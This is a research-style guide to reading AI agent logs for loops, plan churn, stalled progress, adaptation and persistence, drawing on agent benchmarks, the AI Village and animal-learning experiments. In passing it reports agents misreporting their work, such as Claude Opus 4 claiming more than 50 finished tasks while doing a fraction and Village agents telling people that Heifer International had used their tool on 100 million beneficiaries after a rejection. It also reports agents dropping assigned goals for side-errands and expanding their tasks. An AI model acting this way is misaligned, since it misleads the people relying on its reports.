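These rates aren't comparable with TIDE's ratios. DeLoop counts a run as looping if it contains at least one exact repeat, while TIDE reports the share of actions spent in immediate repetition. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 21.3 per cent of its full-history runs by DeLoop's measure, though the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost zero on TIDE's. DeLoop's whole-run label also becomes less useful as runs get longer, because almost any run of a thousand steps will contain an exact repeat. For long runs, the share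 of flagged steps is more useful. On CodeGym, compression raised that share from 6.6 to 24.8 per cent.

### Whether loops cause failure

Looping runs fail more often than other runs. Under compression, Qwen3-8B failed 85 per cent of its looping runs and 68 per cent of the others. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48 and 12 per cent.

Task difficulty may explain part of this gap, because hard tasks take more steps and loops become more frequent as a run goes on. In Qwen3-8B's compressed runs, 4 per cent of the first five steps were loops, compared with 43 per cent of steps 16 to 20.

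A better test is to remove the loops and see whether success improves. Chen, Singh and colleagues first blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose only from 25.1 to 25.3 per cent. They then trained the model on examples from its own runs, with each looping call as the bad example and the first later action that broke the loop as the good one. The loop rate fell from 57.3 to 6.1 per cent, but the success rate rose only to 25.9 per cent.

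For this model, looping looks more like a symptom of being stuck than the reason for failure. The same training raised the success rates of the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B by about seven percentage points, so loops may have kept those models from solving some tasks. The training may also have improved something besides their looping.

Runs that loop can still succeed, as more than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's did. When the harness ended Qwen3-8B's runs as soon as a detector flagged them as stuck, the success rate fell from 25.1 to 21.7 per cent, presumably because some of those runs would have recovered.

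### Why agents loop

**Lost records.** Chen, Singh and colleagues took 300 histories from just after compression and made two versions of each, one with the record of the latest completed call and its result and one without. They sampled Qwen3-8B's next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the call in 3.3 per cent of samples with the record and 48.8 per cent without it. In a related test, a one-line statement of the call and its result prevented repeats almost as well as the original text, so a summary can prevent many repeats without preserving every word.

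Agents also loop when the record of their earlier calls is still in context. With the full history in view, 29.0 per cent of runs looped, so lost records can't explain those loops. Under compression, 25.2 per cent of runs repeated a call that remained in the context word for word. Summaries that explicitly listed past actions didn't solve the problem, and one of them, a ledger of actions already tried, had a loop rate of 62.7 per cent, higher than the ordinary summary's. With the blocker in place, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3 per cent of tasks, about as often as without it. A record also seems to have less effect the further back it is. At points where the agent had looped, it repeated the call in 16.5 per cent of samples with the full history up to the loop, but in only 4.9 per cent when the history stopped right after the call was first executed.

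**Overconfidence.** TIDE measured the entropy of models' actions, which is how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible outputs, and found it markedly lower on looping steps. TIDE concludes that agents loop because they are confidently fixed on a wrong path. But looping could instead cause the low entropy, since repeated text is easy to predict. DeLoop also provides some evidence against TIDE's explanation. If overconfidence were the main cause, choosing actions more randomly should break loops, but it raised Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3 to 63.3 per cent. That result comes from a single set of runs with one small model.

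**Self-reinforcing text.** A language model continues the text it is given, and each repetition in that text can make another more likely. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) traces this finding to work from 2022 and notes that newer models often avoid the simple form of the problem. It also cites studies of reasoning models that loop because they avoid a harder but correct action, or because their attention keeps returning to the same argument. Self-reinforcement seems to conflict with the DeLoop result that a visible record discourages repetition. Perhaps a single record of a call discourages repeating it, while a long series of identical records encourages it, but neither work tests this.

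**Feedback that never changes.** In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) studied agents on a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that block one another. The agent had 20 steps to work out the hidden dependencies and move a target part. With a real robot, OpenAI's o1 solved the puzzle in eight of ten trials, whether it received ordinary camera images or an exact description of every part. It reached that success rate by step 11 with images, but only by step 15 with the description. Zenkri and Brock suspected that errors were helping, because o1 misread the results of its actions in about 22 per cent of steps with images and 5 per cent with the description.

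They tested this with GPT-4o in a simulated lockbox, reporting the opposite of an action's true result with a set probability. They ran 30 trials at each of seven noise levels, from 0 to 60 per cent. The success rate was 23.3 per cent without noise, peaked at about 2.85 times that rate when 40 per cent of the reports were false, and declined at higher noise levels.

Zenkri and Brock found loops in fewer trials when feedback was noisy. They counted any sequence of three or more actions that occurred at least twice in a trial as a loop. About 80 per cent of trials without noise contained one, and the figure was about 26 per cent lower at 40 per cent noise. They suggest that a failed move leaves the puzzle unchanged, so accurate feedback gives the model nothing new to prompt a different action, while a false report accidentally does.

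The noise made the agent's information worse, so the higher success rate isn't evidence of better reasoning. The correlation between loops and success was −0.69, but part of it may arise simply because a trial that succeeds early has fewer steps in which a sequence can recur. Both models are also well behind today's models.

**Missed clicks.** On OSWorld, a set of tasks in real desktop software, clicks made up 31 to 57 per cent of the looping actions of the five agents TIDE examined. TIDE suggests that the agents may choose the right button but misjudge where it is.

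*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes endless loops that arise when a feedback path in the software around the model has no turn limit, timeout, retry limit or budget. The previous section's checks on what the harness supplied also apply here.

### False alarms

*Polling.* An agent that keeps checking its inbox may be waiting for something, and the analyst should find out what. In the museum log, the agent had written to the secretary, and a reply would have changed what it did next. If it hadn't written to anyone, the same checks would have been pointless. The interval also matters, and 200 times a minute is too often to check for a secretary's reply. OpenRouter's *doom loop detection*, a page for developers, describes how to turn off blocking for a tool that repeats harmlessly and how to define which calls count as the same. Ignoring the inbox tool completely would also hide an agent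 that keeps checking for replies when it hasn't written to anyone.

Retrying a failed tool call makes sense if the fault may be temporary, which is likely for "Server busy" but unlikely for "Login expired". When the message is unclear, the analyst can search this log and others from the same system for a case where the same call succeeded after the same error. Such cases may be common, since 29.9 per cent of all repeated calls in Qwen3-8B's compressed runs returned a new observation.

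*Repeated measurement.* Under DeLoop's rule, an identical observation counts as no new information, which is often wrong for tests and measurements. If the museum's booking form sometimes fails, five successful test bookings are better evidence than one. A programmer who edits some code, reruns the tests and sees the same three failures has learned that the edit didn't fix them. The analyst should check whether anything that affects the result changed between the calls, or whether the agent used the results together, for instance by reporting how many attempts had failed. If neither is true, the repeat was probably a loop.

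### Missed loops

DeLoop's rule misses loops when observations differ only in irrelevant details, such as the timestamp or request number in an error message. Removing these details before the comparison fixes this. Even a real difference doesn't prove that a retry was worthwhile. In Qwen3-8B's full-history runs, the odds of failure were twice as high in tasks where a repeated call returned a different result as in tasks without such a repeat. For exact loops, the odds were 1.62 times as high. An analyst should therefore read a sample of the repeats that the detector did not flag.

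With the blocker on, Qwen3-8B proposed repeats in 71.3 per cent of tasks, but only 5.7 per cent contained a loop among the calls that ran. Counts of repeats should therefore include all the calls the model wrote, even those the harness refused.

Repetition can happen outside the log. *Agents of Chaos* found that agents readily started background processes with no stopping condition in response to harmless requests. The log may show a single step while the process runs for days. A list of running processes or a bill for computing time will reveal it.

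Exact matching misses an agent that repeats a failed method in new words, but loosening the match is a poor remedy. Chen, Singh and colleagues also counted near-duplicates, which are calls to the same tool with inputs that differed only slightly, or with different inputs that returned the same observation. These appeared in about three-quarters of Qwen3-8B's full-history tasks and were more common in the tasks it solved than in those it failed, probably because small changes to an input are a normal way to explore.

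A more reliable check is whether earlier feedback in the same obstacle episode had already ruled out each new attempt. If the agent sends the railway club three differently worded invitations and each comes back with "address not found", the second and third are a loop, because new wording couldn't fix the address. A reworded search that finds groups the first search missed isn't a loop, even though it uses the same means, because it produces new information.

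## Recognising task-list churn and activity without progress

An agent can avoid every kind of repetition described so far and still make no progress. It may reword its plan ten times, or read forty articles and use none of them. A program that compares calls and observations usually won't flag this, because each step differs from the ones before.

Five patterns of this kind turn up in logs, and each has an innocent form.

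| Pattern | Sign in the log | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting plans | The list changes far more often than the agent finishes a task | New information changed the plan, or the planning pays off later |
| Writing notes and never reading them | Nothing later in the run draws on the file | Writing helped the model reason, or the note is for a person |
| Collecting research without using it | The facts never reach a decision or a product | The search ruled something out |
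| Waiting without end | Idle steps or checks while other useful work is open | Nothing else can happen until a reply arrives |
| Side-errands that replace the goal | Stated aims mention a file or a tool and no longer mention the goal | The errand removes a real obstacle |

Two tests help distinguish unproductive activity from useful work. The use test traces what happened to each thing the agent produced, and the progress test checks whether the run got closer to its goal. Counting plan edits or unread files isn't enough to make this distinction.

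### The use test

The use test is whether any later action depends on a plan, note or item that the agent produced. The analyst lists these and searches the rest of the log for a specific trace of each, such as a name, number or choice that the agent could have got only from there. In the museum run, notes.md passes if the agent reads in it at step 60 that it has already written to the secretary, and so doesn't send a second email. A general resemblance isn't enough, because an agent that plans to "contact local groups" and then contacts one might have done so without the plan.

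An agent can use its notes or plans without leaving much trace in the log. A harness may put the notes into every prompt, so the agent never opens the file. Writing a plan also puts its text into the context, where it can influence the next few steps. That might justify writing one plan that the agent never opened again, but hardly a fifth rewording when the agent has acted on none of the first four. The agent had no time to use items written in the last few steps, so the analyst should leave them out of the count.

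People may also use an agent's output outside the log. Nakajima told The Cognitive Revolution that before calls with large companies he had a version of BabyAGI list each company's business units and three ideas for each. He glanced through the list and picked a few ideas to talk about. The list was what he wanted, even though no later action by the agent depended on it.

An item can pass the test and still be harmful. In the AI Village, a project where AI agents with their own computers pursue open-ended goals together, the agents offered charities a web tool that checks who qualifies for benefits. According to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the charity Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection, which the agents recorded in memory as proof that the tool was useful, to include in all future outreach. By the end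 they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. The note passes the test because the agents' later actions plainly depended on it, but it made those actions worse.

### The progress test

In the progress test, the analyst plots a quantity relevant to the goal against the number of steps. The analyst should choose the quantity before reading the log, and it should be one that the agent can't raise just by writing more. The number of emails sent, for instance, is a poor choice. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that Claude agents in the Village tried to send about 300 emails to promote their projects, but only dozens got through, and the rest went to addresses that didn't exist.

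*TIDE* turns a progress curve into a single number, the Area Under Variation (AUV):

$$\text{AUV}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P_{t-1}+P_t}{2}$$

Here $P_t$ is the share of tasks the agent has solved within its first $t$ turns, and $T$ is the number of turns in the evaluation. Each term is the average height of the curve between one turn and the next, so the sum is the area under the curve. Dividing by $T$ keeps the result between 0 and 1.

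Suppose two agents attempt the same four tasks with a limit of four turns, and each solves three.

| | $P_0$ | $P_1$ | $P_2$ | $P_3$ | $P_4$ | AUV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Agent B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.16 |

For Agent A, the four terms are 0.25, 0.625, 0.75 and 0.75, which average 0.59. Both agents have a success rate of 75 per cent, but A reached it much sooner. Among the real models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved 80.7 per cent of the household tasks, but their AUVs were 0.590 and 0.629.

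This measure describes a set of tasks that each have a clear finish. For a single task, $P_t$ jumps from 0 to 1 on success or stays at 0, so it doesn't show partial progress. An open-ended goal such as "get more people to come" has no moment of success. The analyst can adapt the measure by replacing $P_t$ with the share of some target that the agent has reached. The two invented museum runs below have a target of signing up 24 new visitors.

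| Step | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: visitors | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0.44 |
| Run 2: visitors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 24 | 0.25 |

Run 1 has the larger area, although it made no progress for 150 steps and ended with half as many visitors. The area gives more weight to early gains, which suits a comparison of speed but hides late drift. It also depends on the target and the number of steps, so areas are comparable only between runs that share both. Flat stretches in the curve are a better way to find churn within a single run.

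A flat stretch can be groundwork for a later gain. If Run 2's agent wrote to the railway club at step 40 and the club's members signed up at step 130, the first hundred steps were useful. The use test helps here because the analyst can trace the sign-ups back to the work that made them possible, whereas Run 1 has no later gain to trace.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI in 2023

The logs of the first famous open-ended agents are full of churn. These failures are poor evidence about current models, but the logs are short and the pattern is easy to see.

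BabyAGI's design encouraged task-list churn. Nakajima told The Cognitive Revolution that before creating new tasks, the program looked up the most similar earlier ones, which at least at first kept it from repeating the same tasks. A rule that favours new tasks reduces repetition, but it may also fill the list with unnecessary ones. In dbt Labs' *The rapid experimentation of AI agents*, Nakajima recalled that at this stage the program "was just generating tasks".

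LangChain published the logs of two BabyAGI runs. In the first, the objective was to write a weather report for San Francisco, and the program had no tools and was limited to three tasks. After the first task, the list had eleven entries, with the report last, after a forecast for the next three months. The model then wrote that it would check the temperature, which it had no tool to do. The next list also had eleven entries, including the dew point and the air quality, and the report was still last when the run ended.

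In the second run the program could search the web. Its first task was to make a to-do list, but the model instead returned a short weather report, which met the whole objective. BabyAGI had no way to detect this, and nine more tasks followed. The agent researched the past month's average wind speed twice, got 3.2 and then 2.7 metres per second, and used neither figure. DeLoop's rule would not flag the second search, because the answer had changed. Two tasks to draw a graph produced only a sentence that mentioned a graph. The list grew from eight entries to twelve and then shrank to six, so anyone measuring progress by the number of open tasks would have thought the run was improving.

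An AutoGPT maintainer described related faults in a GitHub issue opened in September 2023. The maintainer wrote that agents quite often fail to recognise that an action didn't work and carry on as if nothing were wrong. The maintainer also insisted that an agent must not alter or expand its task without the user, and the weather runs show an agent doing so.

Users complained too. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / yoheinakajima/babyagi issues and pull requests* lists BabyAGI issues with titles such as "The task list becomes hyper-focused over time", "Some tasks are repeated many times" and "does it ever end and summarize what has been done so far?" These titles are evidence of what users noticed, but not of how often it happened or why. A forum post, *AutoGPT stuck in brainstorming*, is even weaker evidence. Its writer wanted advertising for a nonprofit and got "Researching" or "Brainstorming for Key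 ideas" more than twenty times in a row.

Nakajima later changed the design in a version called BabyCatAGI. According to E2B's directory of agents, it creates its task list once and passes results between tasks that depend on one another. This removes the step that produced the churn, but the agent can no longer revise its plan in response to what it learns.

### Drift in the AI Village

The AI Village has much longer runs. AI Digest, which runs it, gives each agent a computer, internet access and a group chat with the other agents, and sets a new goal every few weeks. Between April and December 2025, 19 models worked on 16 goals. Each agent keeps a memory file and has to summarise it when it gets too long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the project's summaries of individual goals, which come with a warning that they may contain inaccuracies, so the organisers' own reviews are better evidence where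 the two overlap.

**Plans in place of action.** In July 2025 the organisers asked the agents to design a benchmark for open-ended goals and test themselves on it. AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit* reports that the agents spent the first ten days writing task descriptions and scoring rubrics. Then an organiser told them he would love to see them "actually 'doing stuff'". Claude Opus 4 responded at once and, according to the summary, had finished 50 benchmark tasks by Day 128. Tekofsky writes that Opus 4 claimed more than 50 but had done only a fraction of them. If so, a progress curve drawn from the agent's own count would have greatly overstated its progress.

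Some of the early documents were necessary because the test had to be written before anyone could take it. The evidence of churn is that the writing continued after there were tasks to attempt, until a human stopped it.

Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, describes a faster case. The agents had a tool for asking humans to do things in the physical world, and one agent suggested a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes the plan included time capsules, environmental sensors, an analytics dashboard and activities across 24 time zones. Each addition made sense given the one before, so a reader who judges steps one at a time can miss this kind of growth.

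**Unread records.** Kozobarich also found that the agents wrote onboarding guides without pointing new agents to them, and compiled lessons that they later had to rediscover. Being able to search the Village's history didn't solve the problem. She compares this with TerraLingua, a study of agents in a simulated world, where written artifacts made information more stable only when other agents read and reworked them. The vending-machine runs discussed later also contain unread notes.

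During the benchmark goal, OpenAI's o3 set out to update one row of a scoresheet, found the row missing and began scrolling through the spreadsheet's version history to recover it. It was still scrolling when the goal ended on Day 133. In one report it wrote, "No sheet data were touched—this was pure navigation progress." The search served the goal at first, but it soon took more effort than one row could be worth, and o3 apparently never weighed the two. According to AI Digest's overview of the goals, o3 spent the following week looking through browser history for a spreadsheet, although the goal that week was to complete as many games as possible.

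Agents can also keep working on a task left over from an earlier goal. *The Best Lack All Conviction* describes a week when the goal was to start a Substack newsletter, but the agents spent much of their time debugging a configuration file that apparently belonged to the previous month's project on global poverty. In a log, this shows up as work on an object, such as a repository or a spreadsheet, that the current goal doesn't require.

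An agent's memory can keep it working on a task even after a human has corrected it. *The Persona(lities) of the AI Village* explains that if an agent has recorded 37 interface errors, the correction is only one more line in the file when the agent next summarises it. Still, corrections sometimes work. In December 2025 two Gemini models compiled an "Atlas of Friction", a catalogue of supposed computer faults. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) reports that an organiser told them most of the faults were their own mistakes, and one of them abandoned the catalogue as a waste of time. The catalogue would have been useful if the faults had been real, so it was sensible to drop it after the correction. But Gemini 3 Pro then wrote another document, a "User Guide to a Stable Reality", even though the reason for the catalogue was gone.

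In a 2026 fundraiser, GPT-5.4 kept searching the Village's own history. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, likens this to refreshing a mailbox so that nobody assigns you new tasks. The agents aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, and Kimi K2.6, which arrived late, joined in and then waited. Waiting would have been reasonable if it had just written to donors. Kozobarich mentions one innocent explanation for the neglect of humans, that the agents had rules against contacting strangers.

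The fundraiser brought in $510, compared with about $2,000 for a similar one in 2025. The drop is a poor measure of the agents' strategy. Tekofsky attributes it mainly to a smaller human audience, and in 2025 people could also join the chat and help. Progress depends on outside conditions as well as the agent, so the analyst should check what else changed before blaming the agent for a flat progress curve.

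A metric can also rise without any progress toward the goal. In September 2025 the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment on trust in AI, then discovered that they had never implemented the conditions they meant to compare. They could not use any of the responses to answer their question. The number of usable responses in each condition would have been a better measure of progress.

These cases show that such drift happens, but not how often, because the Village runs one copy of each model, with one memory, among other agents that influence it. Tekofsky also found that models from late 2025 stayed on task much better than those from the spring. For example, o3 regularly abandoned goals for spreadsheets, while GPT-5.2 had not done so.

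### Agents with no task at all

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) tested what models do without an assigned goal, which is a useful comparison for a model that fills its time with spreadsheets when it has one. Szeider ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each. The prompt told the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each of the 18 runs lasted ten cycles, and the agent's closing note in one cycle became its input for the next. Its only tools let it save and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly.

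None of the runs dissolved into random activity. Szeider sorted them into three patterns:

- In seven runs the agent set itself a project and worked through it. All the GPT-5 and o3 runs were of this kind, as was one of Grok 4's.
- In four runs, split among Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the agent ran experiments on itself. One Gemini agent predicted its own next action and got it wrong.
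- In the other seven, including all three by Claude Opus 4.1, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

One o3 run looks very much like strategy. The agent began with ant colonies, invented a route-finding algorithm that marks bad routes with "negative pheromones", worked out some of its mathematics and wrote a simulation in Python. It could not run the code, so it traced the execution in its reasoning and found four bugs. Each product fed into the next, so the run would pass the use test at every step. But a chain of uses is evidence of work towards an assigned goal only if it leads to something the goal requires.

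The order in the log doesn't establish that this agent had adopted a goal of its own, although that is a fair reading. A model with a strong habit of writing project plans would produce the same log. Szeider thinks the patterns most plausibly come from training on human text. Blocking a project to see whether the agent would find another way to finish it could help distinguish a goal from a habit, but nobody did this.

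The consistency within each model is weak evidence too. All the runs used settings that make a model's output vary little, so we would expect similar runs with or without a goal. The prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", and the harness made it reflect and plan between cycles, which supplied some of the order. Three runs is also a small sample. A model that showed a pattern in only 37 per cent of its runs would still show it in three out of three about one time in twenty.

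The study is most useful as a baseline. GPT-5 and o3, the two models Tekofsky describes as neglecting assigned goals for spreadsheets, built projects in all six of their runs without a task. The harnesses differed, so the link is only suggestive. But if a model writes specifications and version numbers when it has no task, the same documents in a fundraising run are little evidence that it is trying to raise money. An analyst who can rerun the agent should run it in the same harness with no goal, then with a different goal, and give weight to the behaviour that changes.

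## Testing for adaptation, persistence and useful resource gathering

The methods so far mostly identify runs that went wrong. A run without loops or churn may still have succeeded by luck or by following a fixed routine, so the analyst also needs positive signs of strategy. Adaptation, persistence and useful resource gathering are especially informative signs, though simpler behavior can look like each of them.

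| Sign | What counts | What can look the same | Rerun with one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | The agent switches to a new means that fits the feedback | Random variation | Give a different reason for the failure |
| Persistence | Effort continues while success is plausible and stops when it isn't | Carrying on regardless | Remove the only thing that makes success possible |
| Resource gathering | The agent spends the resource on the goal, or gathers more when it needs more | Collecting whatever is in reach | Remove the need but leave the resource |

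Each rerun changes something that should matter to an agent pursuing the goal and keeps everything else the same. These tests are modeled on an experiment on rats.

### Outcome devaluation

A rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing because it expects food, or because the sight of the lever sets off a habit. Both kinds of pressing look the same while the rat wants the food. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, told them apart by making the food undesirable. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them another type for free. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but without getting any food, the group with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

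The control group matters because its rats had also acquired an aversion. If the procedure had simply made rats less active, both groups would have slowed down equally. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) explains why the final test gave no food. If pellets had followed the presses, the rats could have learned directly that pressing now brought something unpleasant. Without pellets, they had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad. A rat acting from habit keeps pressing, even though it would refuse the pellet if offered one.

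The same action can be goal-directed in one setting and habitual in another. In experiments that Bouton reviews, rats could earn pellets by pressing a lever only while a tone was playing. Rats that earned a pellet during every tone eventually pressed out of habit, while those rewarded in only half of the tones still pressed less when the pellets lost their value. A devaluation result for an agent may likewise apply only to the setting where the agent was tested.

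The test is harder to interpret when an agent performs a sequence of actions. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. After the sugar water was followed by illness, the rats did less of the second action but just as much of the first. In a second experiment, the first action also declined if the rats had tasted the sugar water again before the test. An agent might similarly stop sending invitations but keep collecting addresses for a while. The analyst should therefore look first at the action closest to the outcome, and give the agent time to take in the change before calling the earlier steps habitual.

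### Devaluation in agent terms

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a version for language-model agents but have not run it. An experimenter would train two copies of an agent to earn rewards, one briefly and one at length, then make one reward worthless, with or without telling the agent. The experimenter would then test both copies without feedback.

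Most analysts can't retrain the agent, but they can often restart it from a saved point. Suppose the museum agent has written to nine clubs and is about to write to a tenth. The analyst wants to know whether it is still doing this to bring in visitors.

1. Restore the context, files and accounts exactly as they were before the tenth message, and send outgoing mail to a dummy mailbox.
2. Start 40 copies. Tell 20 of them that the museum has cancelled all future Saturday talks. Tell the other 20 that it has cancelled all future Friday concerts.
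3. Give no replies to the invitations, so that nothing during the test can teach the agent whether they work.
4. Count the copies in each group that send another invitation within 20 steps.

If 18 copies write to another club after the concert message and only three do after the talk message, the invitations depended on the value of attendance. If about 18 write in both groups, the agent was probably following a routine. Before concluding that, the analyst should ask a separate copy what the invitations are for and whether the talks are still on, because an agent that misunderstood the message would also keep writing to clubs.

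The message should be about the outcome, because an instruction such as "Stop inviting people" would only test whether the agent obeys. A silent change, such as deleting the talks from the museum's calendar, is a harder test because the agent may never open the calendar.

The test needs many copies because a model chooses its words partly at random, so identical copies may act differently. Animal researchers have a further problem, because no two animals have the same history. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* handles this by testing every mouse twice, once after it has had its fill of the reward it had worked for and once after its fill of a different flavour. This problem doesn't arise for copies of an agent restarted from one saved point, because they share their whole past.

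Schulz and Scheuber raise a difficulty that doesn't arise with rats. A language model has been trained on many accounts of people who stop preparing for cancelled events, so it may stop because text about cancellations usually continues that way. This is a serious problem for anyone claiming that the model shares a psychological process with humans. It matters less to an analyst judging a log, who claims only that the actions depended on their expected effects. Still, a less familiar change makes a better test. The analyst could tell the agent that the museum's funder now counts only visitors under 18. An agent trying to raise that count would switch from railway clubs to schools, while one following the usual pattern of an invitation campaign would write to the next club.

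### Adaptation

An agent adapts when it changes its method in response to feedback. Random variation also produces new methods, and some of them work, as happened in the lockbox experiments with false reports. Success after a change is therefore weak evidence that the agent understood why its last attempt failed.

In the log, a change is evidence of adaptation when it addresses the feedback the agent received. For example, the museum agent shrank its picture after the town calendar rejected the picture as too big. If the agent had changed the title, then the date, then the picture, it would also have got the listing accepted eventually, but only the last change would have addressed the error.

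Repeating a call is sometimes the right response to an error. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sort tool errors by what the agent should do next. It should repeat the call after a dropped connection, correct the call when the error identifies a wrong value, and stop and tell the user when the service denies permission. For other errors, such as a missing file, the right action depends on the context. They also warn that repeating a call isn't safe, even after a temporary error, if the first call may have gone through, since the agent could, for example, make the same payment twice.

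Their experiments show how much the harness can affect whether a model adapts to an error. When a temporary error appeared in the tool's result, as it usually does, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37 per cent of cases. When the harness removed the failed call and put the same error in a note attached to the user's message, those five models almost always acted correctly. After a permission refusal, Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95 per cent of cases with the ordinary error, but in only 2 per cent when the harness deleted the failed call and added a note that retrying couldn't help. It stopped in 100 per cent of cases when the harness kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message. An analyst comparing two agents' ability to adapt should first check that both received their errors in the same form.

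An agent can also recover from an error without adapting. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks. The agents recovered from 725 of them without outside help. In 172 of these recoveries, nearly a quarter, the annotators found no point where the agent acknowledged the error or took a step aimed at correcting it. One example is an agent that keeps switching between two product pages although it has already identified which product qualifies, then picks the right one without anything in the log to explain why it stopped switching.

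Duan and colleagues also looked for learning within a run. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0 per cent of later errors of the same type and 47.5 per cent of later errors of other types. They suggest that agents reuse what worked before. But an error an agent has already recovered from is likely to be of a type it handles well, so the gap could appear without learning. A fairer comparison would be with the same agent's recovery rate in other runs when that type of error first occurs.

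In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a set of tasks called ToolMaze to distinguish replanning from trial and error. Each task needs a chain of tools, and the researchers worked out every valid route in advance. They made one tool fail, either with a visible error or with a plausible but wrong answer, and each kind of failure could be temporary or permanent. The table gives the percentage of tasks that two models completed with the standard prompt and with one that alerted the models to possible failures.

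| Model and prompt | No fault | Visible, temporary | Visible, permanent | Hidden, temporary | Hidden, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, alerted | 76.3 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, alerted | 68.8 | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |

Hidden faults were by far the worst because the models trusted the wrong answers. An agent can't adapt to a failure it hasn't noticed, so a log that shows it carrying on after a plausible wrong answer is evidence of poor checking, but is little evidence of how it would respond to a known obstacle. Part of the alerted models' flexibility also came from the prompt.

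Constant change isn't a good sign by itself either. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents often made some progress, then drifted away from every workable route and didn't return. Frequently, they had already found tools that would have moved them forward but didn't choose them.

To settle a doubtful case, the analyst can restart copies of the agent from the point just before it reads the error and give them different messages. In the calendar episode, one group of copies would read that the picture is too large, another that the date is in the past, and a third that the server is busy. An adaptive agent should shrink the picture, correct the date or wait, respectively. An agent that is merely varying its actions should produce much the same mix of actions in all three groups. The messages should name the cause but not the remedy, because otherwise the agent could pass by following instructions.

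### Persistence

Persistence counts as strategy when the agent keeps trying while success is plausible and stops when it isn't. The rival explanation is that the agent, or its harness, continues regardless. Both explanations predict continued effort while success is plausible, so the most useful part of the log comes after it stops being plausible.

How quickly hope should fade depends on the fault. Suppose an unclear error is equally likely to be temporary or permanent, and that each retry has a one-in-two chance of working if it is temporary. After $n$ failed retries, the probability that the fault is temporary is

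$$P(\text{temporary}\mid n\text{ failures})=\frac{\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\right)^n}{\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\right)^n+\tfrac12}=\frac{1}{1+2^n}$$

If an error has a 50 per cent chance of being temporary, and each retry has a 50 per cent chance of working when it is, the next retry has a 17 per cent chance of working after one failed retry, 6 per cent after three and 1.5 per cent after five. A sixth retry may still be reasonable if it does no harm, but not if each one sends another email to the club's secretary. The two starting figures are invented, and an analyst can replace them with the rates at which similar errors cleared in other logs.

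A fixed limit on attempts would be simpler but would misjudge some runs. In Duan and colleagues' data, half of the recoveries on desktop tasks took no more than two steps, but the longest took 78. On web tasks, half took no more than three steps, and the longest took 48. The number of attempts is less informative than what the agent learned from each one.

Psychologists measure people's persistence by giving them anagrams, some of which have no solution, according to *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). Several experiments now give agents tasks that can't be solved. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) had three models solve a set of tasks, identified the tools that every successful run had used, and removed those tools. This produced 1,036 tasks that should be impossible. People checked 283 of them and confirmed that over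 94 per cent were impossible.

Nine models then had to judge whether each task was possible. They wrongly decided to proceed in anywhere from 23.5 per cent of cases (GPT-5.5) to 73.9 per cent (Qwen3.5-9B). Splitting the work between a planning agent and an executing agent cut the average from 54.6 to 17.5 per cent, so how the software is arranged matters here too. The models judged each task before starting it, so the results measure foresight. An agent that starts an impossible task might still stop after its first failure.

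*AgentAbstain* (2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each task and hold back in the other. The pairing keeps an agent that always acts from passing as persistent, or one that always refuses from passing as prudent. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5 per cent of pairs. On average, the models were 21 percentage points better at acting than at holding back. Because most of these models tend to keep going anyway, continued effort is weaker evidence of goal-directed strategy than holding back when appropriate. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found the same tendency in work without tools, where models kept reasoning about arithmetic puzzles beyond their ability when they should have admitted they couldn't solve them.

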